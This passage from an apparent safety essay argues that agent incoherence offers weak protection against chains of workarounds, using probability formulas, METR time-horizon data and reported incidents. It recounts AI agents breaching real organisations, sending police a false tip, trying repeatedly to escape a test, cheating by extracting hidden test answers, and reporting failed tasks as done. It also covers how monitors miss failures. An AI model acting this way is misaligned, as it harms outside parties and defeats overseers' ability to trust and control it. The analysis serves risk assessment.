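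An agent that has lost the thread can do only as much harm as its permissions allow, but that is a lot if it controls a power plant. The timing of the derailment also matters. Suppose an agent finds the stray key at action 40, logs in to the second system at action 60 and derails at action 150. The derailment may prevent further workarounds, but the agent's random actions can now also damage the second system, which its original permissions did not cover. Derailment is much safer before the first successful workaround than after it, and nothing in Backlund and Petersson's results suggests that it reliably happens that early.

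The claim about visibility holds for only some accidents. People soon notice a deleted database, and a supplier who gets a legal threat every morning will complain. But the errors in the Microsoft experiment were silent, and on that evidence errors become harder to see as models improve, because better models corrupt content instead of deleting it. Misconduct by a coherent agent can be even harder to see. If the agent running a vending business joins a secret cartel, the owner sees only a profitable year. Completed chains aren't always hidden, though. In the invented case, several other programs broke as soon as the agent changed the setting.

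Visibility matters mainly because it lets someone repair the damage. An operator who sees at once that a database has been deleted can restore it from a recent backup, but can do little without one. Even a backup may not help with silent corruption, because by the time anyone notices the error, the backup may contain it too.

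## Whether a few successful chains are enough

If only one run in a thousand completes a dangerous chain, premise 5 correctly implies that the total danger is small for a company that runs an agent ten times. But companies run agents many more times than that, and for some kinds of harm a single success is enough.

### One success in many runs

If each run completes a dangerous chain with probability *p*, it fails to do so with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

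P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is 0.1%, a hundred runs give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, a thousand runs give 63%, and five thousand give more than 99%. The chance is about 63% when the number of runs equals 1/*p*.

| Chance per run | 1,000 runs | 30,000 runs | 1 million runs | 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
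| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 26% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.1% | 63% |

The last column is plausible. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If each run took an hour, the platform would complete 720,000 runs a day, and a dangerous chain with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in each run would succeed at least once on about half of all days.

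Premise 5 can still hold if *p* is low enough, but small tests can't show that it is. A tester who sees no dangerous chain in 300 runs can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

### What repeated sampling found

Researchers first studied repeated attempts as a way to help models succeed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models the same problems up to 10,000 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt solved it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% with one complete agent run per fault and 56% with 250. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

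These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula gives when *p* is the average success rate. With *p* at 15.9%, 250 attempts would solve practically every fault, and with *p* at 0.02%, 10,000 attempts would solve 86% of the programming problems. The actual gains are smaller because problems vary in difficulty, and repetition helps little with those a model almost never solves. Models from the older Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

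Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On each single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems improves more slowly because a few problems have extremely low success rates. They found the same pattern when they tried to get models to answer harmful requests, except with Llama 3 8B, which answered every request within the permitted number of attempts.

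A newer method, from Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues' *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), estimates how success rates vary across problems, applies the formula to each rate, and averages the results. From small samples, it predicted the outcome of up to 1,000 attempts per problem more accurately than earlier methods, including one from some of the same researchers that gave consistently low predictions for large numbers of attempts. The researchers' data couldn't reveal success rates below one in 10,000, and they note that developers need to predict for far more attempts than the study covered.

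The variation in agents' success rates across problems is good news for a defender only if their own system is one of the hard ones. Well-defended systems lower the average success rate, but this doesn't make weak systems any safer.

Repeated sampling also has a limit that doesn't apply to dangerous chains. A developer has to pick the correct answer out of thousands, which is hard without an automatic check, but a dangerous chain does its damage whether or not anyone can tell which run completed it. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best score after selecting a final answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

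### Runs that succeed or fail together

Runs of the same agent often share a cause of success or failure. Suppose that one system in ten has an old access key that an agent can find, that 1% of runs on those systems end in a breach, and that runs on the other systems never do. The average rate is still 0.1%. If a thousand runs are each on a different, randomly chosen system, the chance of at least one breach is 63%, as before. If they are all on the same randomly chosen system, the chance is only 10%.

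| A thousand runs with an average success rate of 0.1% | Chance of at least one success | Average successes when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| All on one system, which has a one-in-ten chance of being weak | 10% | 10 |
| All succeed or all fail | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In every row, the expected number of successes is one. A shared cause makes it less likely that at least one run succeeds, but more likely that others succeed if one does. If one success would do all the harm, the defender is better off with correlated runs.

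Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations shows how strong the correlation can be. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, which would give a 4% chance of at least one success in a thousand independent runs. But all six took place in one outside partner's test environment, where a configuration error had left machines connected to the internet. Four involved the same organisation, because an invented target shared its name with a real web domain. The average is therefore a poor guide to the next thousand runs, in which the rate might be far lower without such errors or far higher with another coincidence of names.

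### Runs that pass on what they learn

The formula also fails if one run can use what another has found. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, since they assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success.

Keeping progress helps across separate runs much as it does within one. In the ten-link chain, each link has an even chance of success. If a run ends at its first failure but saves the keys and access it has gained, so that the next run starts at the link where it stopped, completing the chain takes an average of 11 runs instead of about a thousand. This requires a place to store the gains, such as a shared folder, and access that remains valid between runs.

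Experiments on ordinary tasks have shown smaller benefits. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their memories reached a 62% success rate on a question-answering test after 50 questions each. A single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate, so sharing saved time but did not reduce the total number of questions needed. In *CORAL* (2026), four agents tried to speed up a piece of low-level code. Attempts that built on another agent's work improved on earlier results 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts. Part of that gap may exist because agents chose to build on the most promising work. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents working in isolation ended with a worse result than a team that shared its findings, though the isolated agents also ran fewer experiments, 50 compared with 71.

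These agents mostly shared knowledge, which raises the chance of completing a step in a chain. Sharing a working password removes the step altogether, so the gain for a chain of workarounds could be much greater.

Shared knowledge can also be wrong. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, found that a saved library of skills helped most when a model succeeded sometimes but not reliably, and that a false belief in the library spread to later tasks. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tools with incomplete documentation. The agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without earlier experience, in all tasks with experience that still applied, and in 23% when the tool had changed since they gained the experience. Regularly changing passwords and moving files may therefore protect a defender more against agents that share notes than against agents that start afresh.

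### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer needs *p* to apply the formula, but it may be too small to observe in any practical test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate the risk. The team, mostly at Anthropic, measured each test query's "elicitation probability", which is the probability that the model's answer would show some unwanted behaviour, even when this was far too low for the behaviour to appear in practice. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they studied how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

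Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law, shrinking by a constant factor each time *n* is multiplied by ten. As an invented example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4, so −log *Q*(*n*) halves. If it keeps halving, one query in 10,000 will reach 10^−2, and one in 100,000 will reach 10^−1. No query in a test of 1,000 would be likely to produce the behaviour, but a set of 100,000 would probably include one that produces it in a tenth of its answers.

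The team fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in each test and extrapolated. To get the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour, they used the many-runs formula with a separate probability for each query:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The researchers checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries, mostly requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the single worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts of the combined risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method. The simpler method also underestimated the risk from the worst query 72% of the time, compared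 with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

An estimate that is off by a factor of 20 can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not a 1% risk from a 20% risk. Jones and colleagues never tested an extrapolation of more than a thousandfold, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. They also asked models to choose between two actions, one of which would gain power, avoid shutdown or copy the model elsewhere. Their forecasts for these choices were quite accurate, but they caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does on open-ended tasks.

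In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI addressed the problem of realistic queries by simulating the traffic a new model would receive. Counting the misbehaviour gave informative estimates of the rates after release. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this approach loses resolution when events are rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses rarity by altering a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results to estimate the original model's rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that such estimates become unreliable if the altered model seldom fails in the ways the original does.

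### Starting a chain and finishing it

Jones and colleagues scored single answers. For an agent, this is closer to the chance of starting a chain than to the chance of finishing one. The chance of a dangerous run is the product of the two:

*p* = *s* × *f*

Let *s* be the chance that a run starts a dangerous chain, and *f* the chance that a chain finishes once started. Incoherence protects mainly by lowering *f*, but it can also raise *s*, because an agent that loses track of a rule may be more likely to start a chain. A chain can also stop for better reasons than failure. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model compromised an application, then stopped when it recognised that the application belonged to an outsider.

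Two agents with the same *p* can differ greatly in how much warning they give. Suppose one agent starts a chain in every run and finishes it once in a thousand runs. On average, it will fail 999 times before it first succeeds. Another agent starts a chain in only one run out of a thousand but always finishes it. Both have a *p* of 0.1%, but the second agent's first success comes with no failed attempts before it to serve as a warning.

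### Harms that take more than one success

Some harms are complete as soon as one chain succeeds. Nobody can take back a secret once an agent has published it, or restore a deleted file that had no backup. The right measure of risk for these harms is the chance of at least one success, and premise 5 fails whenever the number of runs approaches 1/*p*.

Other harms require many successes. Suppose an attacker has to breach five separate computers to shut down a service, and *p* is 0.1%. A thousand independent runs would give only a 0.4% chance of five or more successes, compared with 63% for at least one. Premise 5 seems much more plausible here, but ten thousand runs would raise the chance to 97%. With a thousand runs, correlation, which helped the defender before, now helps the attacker. If the computers share a setup that has a one-in-ten chance of being weak, and runs succeed 1% of the time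 against a weak setup, a thousand runs have almost a 10% chance of producing five successes.

A third kind of harm depends on keeping access. If defenders have a 5% chance each day of discovering and removing an intruder, the intruder has a 21% chance of lasting a month. A long campaign also gives an agent more time to lose track of its goal, so incoherence should protect best against this kind of harm.

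But a campaign can span several runs. Anthropic has described an attack on about 50 organisations in which an agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Each agent had to stay coherent only for its own task. This attack was deliberate, and an accidental chain would probably lack its organisation. An agent that works on the same project every day and saves notes could still reuse access it gained earlier.

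### Failed attempts as warnings

A good objection to the many-runs formula is that it assumes all the runs happen at once and nobody learns from them. A failed chain, like a failed login within a run, can alert a defender, who may close the gap before later runs reach it. If *f* is low, many chains should fail before the first one succeeds.

Suppose a defender notices each failed chain with probability *d* and then prevents all later ones. The chance that a chain succeeds before the defender notices a failure is

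*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*d*)

| Chance that a started chain finishes (*f*) | Defender notices 50% of failures | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

When *f* is low and the defender is attentive, the protection is very strong and doesn't weaken as the number of runs grows. This is probably the best argument for premise 5. But a low success rate gives little protection by itself. If the defender notices only one failure in a hundred, an agent with *f* at 1% still has an even chance of succeeding before the defender notices a failure.

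Testers can collect some of these warnings before release. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, partly to bring out rare behaviour.

After release, monitoring can produce more warnings than people can read. Anthropic's automatic monitor screens agents' actions before they take effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000. There were more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked at least 21,000, and an unknown share of those were false alarms. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them reach a human. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the automated review selects the transcripts that most need human attention.

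Some failures are hard to recognize. In *Experience Rot*, the agents described the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation. One agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting with two attendees, but it had stored the meeting with none. Help Net Security points out that an attack can also consist of several interactions that each appear harmless on their own.

The calculation also assumes that the defender reacts at once, but defenders have been slower than that. On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police system treated it as spam, so the harm was slight, but Anthropic discovered the tip only on September 28, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police called the delay unacceptable. If an agent started one dangerous chain a day and finished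 1% of them, it would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once during a 72-day delay.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports an earlier case, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its test impossible to complete and tried eight times to leave it before attacking an outside machine. The warning was unusually clear, and a person watching the run could have ended it after the first attempt to leave.

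When companies do notice such incidents, they can respond forcefully. According to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing for about a month after the incidents it disclosed in July, built a system that can block escape attempts and alert a human, and moved about 150 engineers to security work. After the false police tip and similar cases, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. The US government then told AI companies to notify those affected and fix such incidents, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

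These responses support the defenders' argument, since fairly minor incidents led to measures that may prevent worse ones. But Anthropic started the July review because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The earliest break-in the review found dated from April, and it took a successful attack at another company, rather than a series of failed ones, to draw attention to the problem.

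### More runs and fewer warnings

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable systems are more likely to develop hidden aims and deceive their developers. People use them more, with wider permissions and less supervision. The systems are also better at causing harm or escaping control when they try. The post guesses that, if developers made no special effort against hidden misalignment, systems able to speed up AI research tenfold would pose a risk about as bad as a 5% chance of AI takeover. It describes its numbers as very uncertain.

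The post is about AI systems that deliberately work against people. An agent that is only trying to make a test pass isn't doing that, so the first reason matters less for chains of workarounds. The other two still apply, and their effects multiply. Suppose a company replaces its agent with a better one and runs it ten times as often. Training has made the new agent one-fifth as likely to start a dangerous chain, but it finishes 10% of those it starts instead of 1%. The company should expect 20 times as many completed dangerous chains.

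The company would also have less warning, because an average of nine failures would come before each success instead of 99. If the company trusted the new agent enough to watch it less, and noticed 10% of failures instead of 50%, the chance of a success before the first noticed failure would rise from 2% to 53%.

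## Whether reliability improves with capability

That example assumed that the better agent would finish ten times as many of its chains. Premise 6 assumes instead that incoherence will do as much to stop dangerous chains in more capable AI systems as it does now. This could be true, because an agent might learn to do harder things some of the time while still making mistakes on easy ones, and so become more capable without becoming more reliable. Some researchers think this is roughly what has happened since 2024. The time-horizon data suggest otherwise, though much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of reliability.

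### Why small gains matter

An agent that succeeds at each link half the time completes a ten-link chain in 0.1% of runs. At 80% per link it completes 11%, and at 90% it completes 35%. One retry per link raises all three figures.

| Chance of success per attempt | Ten links, one attempt each | Ten links, two attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
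| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

Most of the protection disappears while the agent still looks unreliable. An agent that fails at one step in five would seem clumsy to its user, but it completes about a hundred times as many chains as one that fails at half its steps. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% less than triples the number of completed chains. So premise 6 can fail without any breakthrough, through an improvement that a user might hardly notice.

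### Time horizons in 2026

In early 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Both horizons grew about sixteenfold in little more than a year, but the comparison is rough because METR changed some of its tasks in between.

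Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that a 50% success rate has nothing to do with reliable performance. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons supports him. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Compared with OpenAI's earlier o3, the 50% horizon had risen by about half and the 80% horizon by only a quarter. Ord notes that Claude Opus 4.5 similarly had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% one. This puzzled him, and he suspected noise.

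But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters less to premise 6 than the direction in which both are moving. The length of a dangerous chain depends on the locks and permissions in the agent's way, and a better agent doesn't make it longer. Suppose a chain is as hard as a one-hour task. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes it half the time. If each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, as in METR's earlier data, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours completes it about 91% of the time. This is a large gain in reliability, even if the new agent's 80% horizon is still only a quarter of its 50% horizon. It is consistent with Ord's account of the survival curves, in which newer models had a hazard rate that was lower by the same factor at every point in a task, while the shape of the curve hardly changed.

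Nobody has measured this trend at very high success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons do. Premise 6 can be assessed without that measurement, but the assessment counts against it, because a ten-link chain becomes fairly likely to succeed well before each link reaches 99%.

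A time horizon also isn't a pure measure of reliability, which is the share of repeated attempts at the same task that succeed. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A longer horizon could therefore mean that the agent succeeds more consistently on tasks where its results were mixed, or that it now always succeeds on some tasks it used to always fail. Either change lets an agent past more obstacles, but the second is worse for the defender in one respect, because it lets the agent past obstacles that retrying didn't help with before.

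### What METR can no longer measure

Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models solve most of them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The same revision raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who called such measurements "extremely noisy".

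METR published a new version in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length still doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and don't cover an 80% success rate, but they suggest that the growth hadn't stopped by late 2026, which premise 6 would need.

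### When cheating counts as success

METR normally marks a run as failed if the agent cheats, which means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score. The model cheated so much that its result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

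| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | far outside the range METR trusts |

Nearly all of these cheats fit the definition of a workaround. The first row estimates what the agent achieves within the rules, and the last row estimates what it achieves by any means. The last row is the better guide to dangerous chains of action, because a breach is still a breach if the agent broke a rule to achieve it. GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos on the first measure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, but far ahead of both on the last.

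The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it didn't believe the model was significantly ahead of the state of the art. An agent that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure probably understates what the agent can do without cheating. A test environment may also be easier to exploit than a bank. METR adds that prompts and task wording can influence how much a model cheats. The safe conclusion is that workarounds turned many failed or doubtful runs on long tasks into successful ones.

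METR's standard time horizons throughout the chart don't count successes achieved by forbidden means, so they underestimate how many obstacles a cheating model can get past.

A more capable model need not use more workarounds, though. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a rate too low to appear in a test can still matter over millions of runs. But the fall from 48% to nothing observed is large, and it is the best evidence that training can make chains start less often even as agents get better at finishing them. It does not support premise 6 as stated, because the protection in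 this case would come from the agent's restraint rather than its incoherence.

### An attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a version of the model saved later in training completed it in six of ten.

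An agent with a 50% chance of passing each step and no retries would complete all 32 steps about once in four billion attempts. If all steps are equally hard, finishing three times in ten requires about a 96.3% chance of passing each step, and finishing six times in ten requires about 98.4%. Under these simplifying assumptions, the share of completed attacks doubled as the chance of getting stuck at a step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%.

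Ten attempts per version are too few to establish the doubling. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps is also hard to compare with the other figures, because it could come from many attempts that stopped halfway or from a mixture of early failures and near-complete attacks. Even so few attempts show that 32 successive steps no longer reliably stop an agent.

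The institute set the attack as the task, so the result measures the chance of finishing a chain but not of starting one. Its agents also had an advantage over an agent that stumbles into a chain, because a designed exercise has a route to the end and the agent is told what to look for. An agent trying to make a test pass may never find the first link. But the invented breach of the second system took only three links, compared with 32 in the institute's exercise, and at 96.3% per link an agent would complete all three 89% of the time.

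### A study that found little improvement

The most thorough evidence for premise 6 comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. A Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles refunds and bookings for simulated airline customers. The team used only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times.

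The overall reliability score averages how consistent an agent is across runs, how well it handles changed conditions, and how well it predicts its own success. Over 24 months of releases, the score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

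This looks like a direct contradiction of METR's chart, but the Princeton team deliberately made its measures independent of how often an agent succeeds. Its formula for outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds on every task 10% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that succeeds 90% of the time. By this measure nothing has changed between the two. Yet the first would complete ten such tasks in a row about once in ten billion attempts, and the second 35% of the time.

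The measure suits the team's purpose, which is to tell companies whether they can depend on an agent. An agent that issues refunds has to succeed every time, while an agent attempting a breach has to succeed only once. Researchers measure the first with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, and the second with pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and makes five independent attempts, pass^5 is 33% and pass@5 is 99.97%. The Princeton team found that the two measures diverge in current agents, which often fail at tasks they have shown they can do. This inconsistency is a serious fault in an agent doing a company's work, but it makes little difference in an intruder that can try again.

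Newer models may be improving by the stricter measure as well. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, that score would require about 91% accuracy on each attempt. However, a single figure can't show a trend, and this one comes from the company that sells the model.

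Two of the Princeton team's other findings are relevant to chains of workarounds. The team deliberately made a fifth of the agents' tool calls fail, some with login errors, and most models did about as well as before. It is right for agents to carry on through temporary errors, but this result means that error messages alone won't stop many of them. More encouragingly, the newest models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. Another language model judged the violations, which adds some uncertainty. As with GPT-6 Astra's result, better models seem to have become more obedient, at least on tests of this kind, without becoming much more consistent.

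### Reliability at real work

OpenAI has published figures on the research tasks its staff delegate to agents. Unlike benchmarks, these tasks lack clear instructions and automatic scoring. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But people still stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. A success with human help is weak evidence that an agent could complete a long chain alone, because the person may have made the correction that kept the run going.

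Naam read those first figures as showing that reliability on real research had stayed flat. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a longer period and counts tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on the shorter ones. But OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, so they may partly have learned to pick tasks that agents are good at, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code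 to serve models to users.

In his newer argument, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts predict.

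Naam makes a strong case that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in an office, but it is weaker as a defence of premise 6. If an agent completes 16-minute tasks 80% of the time, it completes ten in a row 11% of the time, or 66% of the time if it can retry each task once. Slow growth would delay the loss of protection, but by these figures much of that protection has already gone.

The reasons agents fail at real work also matter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists research judgment, software quality and experiment planning among their weaknesses. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, and none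 met Epoch AI's standard for employees. A workaround doesn't have to meet such a standard. An agent that tries a password finds out at once whether it works, and a breach can succeed even if the code is badly written.

In this respect, getting past a lock is more like a benchmark task than like research. But a real system may respond to a single mistake by locking the account or alerting someone, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own caveat that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake. METR's horizons will therefore overstate how well an agent would do against such a system. For a poorly watched system, they may be a better guide than the figures from OpenAI's offices.

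### What makes long runs more reliable

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Developers can extend time horizons further in several ways, but whether each one also helps an agent complete an unintended chain of actions depends on details that benchmark scores don't measure.

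Training on long tasks rewards an agent for reaching the end, so it learns to notice when an approach has failed and try another. The same skill can help it get around limits on its permissions. There is no obvious way to teach an agent to persist when it hits a bug but not when it hits one of these limits, unless the training also penalises it for ignoring them. The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that developers can teach this kind of restraint when they try.

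An agent can check its own work for errors, by asking whether its last step worked, or for permission, by asking whether the step was allowed. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step half the time, notices 80% of its failures, and then tries once more. This raises its chance of completing each step to 70%, and its chance of completing ten steps from 0.1% to 3%. Now suppose it also checks for permission before each step and stops itself 30% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten falls back to 0.1%. A fairly poor permission check can therefore cancel the gain from a good error check, but only if the agent judges each step separately. If it reasons its way past the first permission check and applies the same excuse to the others, the chance falls only to 2%.

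External memory, such as a file of notes, lets an agent continue after its context window fills up. It also helps an agent continue an unintended chain of actions, since the notes may include access keys. Notes can restrain an agent if the developer puts the rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session and cannot edit. By default, though, an agent will mostly record what helps with its task.

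Of the four, summarised context seems the most dangerous relative to its benefit to ordinary work. It keeps a run going for longer, but the summaries can drop prohibitions, as in the mailbox example. This is easy to fix, because the software can copy the original instructions word for word into each new context instead of summarising them. The developer has a commercial reason to do this, since it would also help the agent do its proper job, but has no such reason to add a check that stops the agent from using a convenient key.

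### Longer tasks for better agents

A defender of premise 6 can accept all of this and reply that companies won't leave better agents on one-hour tasks. Companies will give them day-long tasks, then week-long ones, so agents will always work near the limit of their reliability and fail often. This is a reasonable prediction. OpenAI's researchers already delegate work that agents fail at more than half the time, and their agents' daily running time rose elevenfold, according to The Rundown AI.

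But the reply is based on a confusion between task length and chain length. Suppose a company always gives its agent tasks as long as the agent's 50% horizon, and reaching the second system is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's slope then gives the following results.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Success at the assigned task | Success at the one-hour chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 76% |
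| 16 hours | 50% | 91% |
| 64 hours | 50% | 97% |

The agent looks as unreliable as ever to the company, but the second system has lost nearly all the protection it got from the agent's mistakes.

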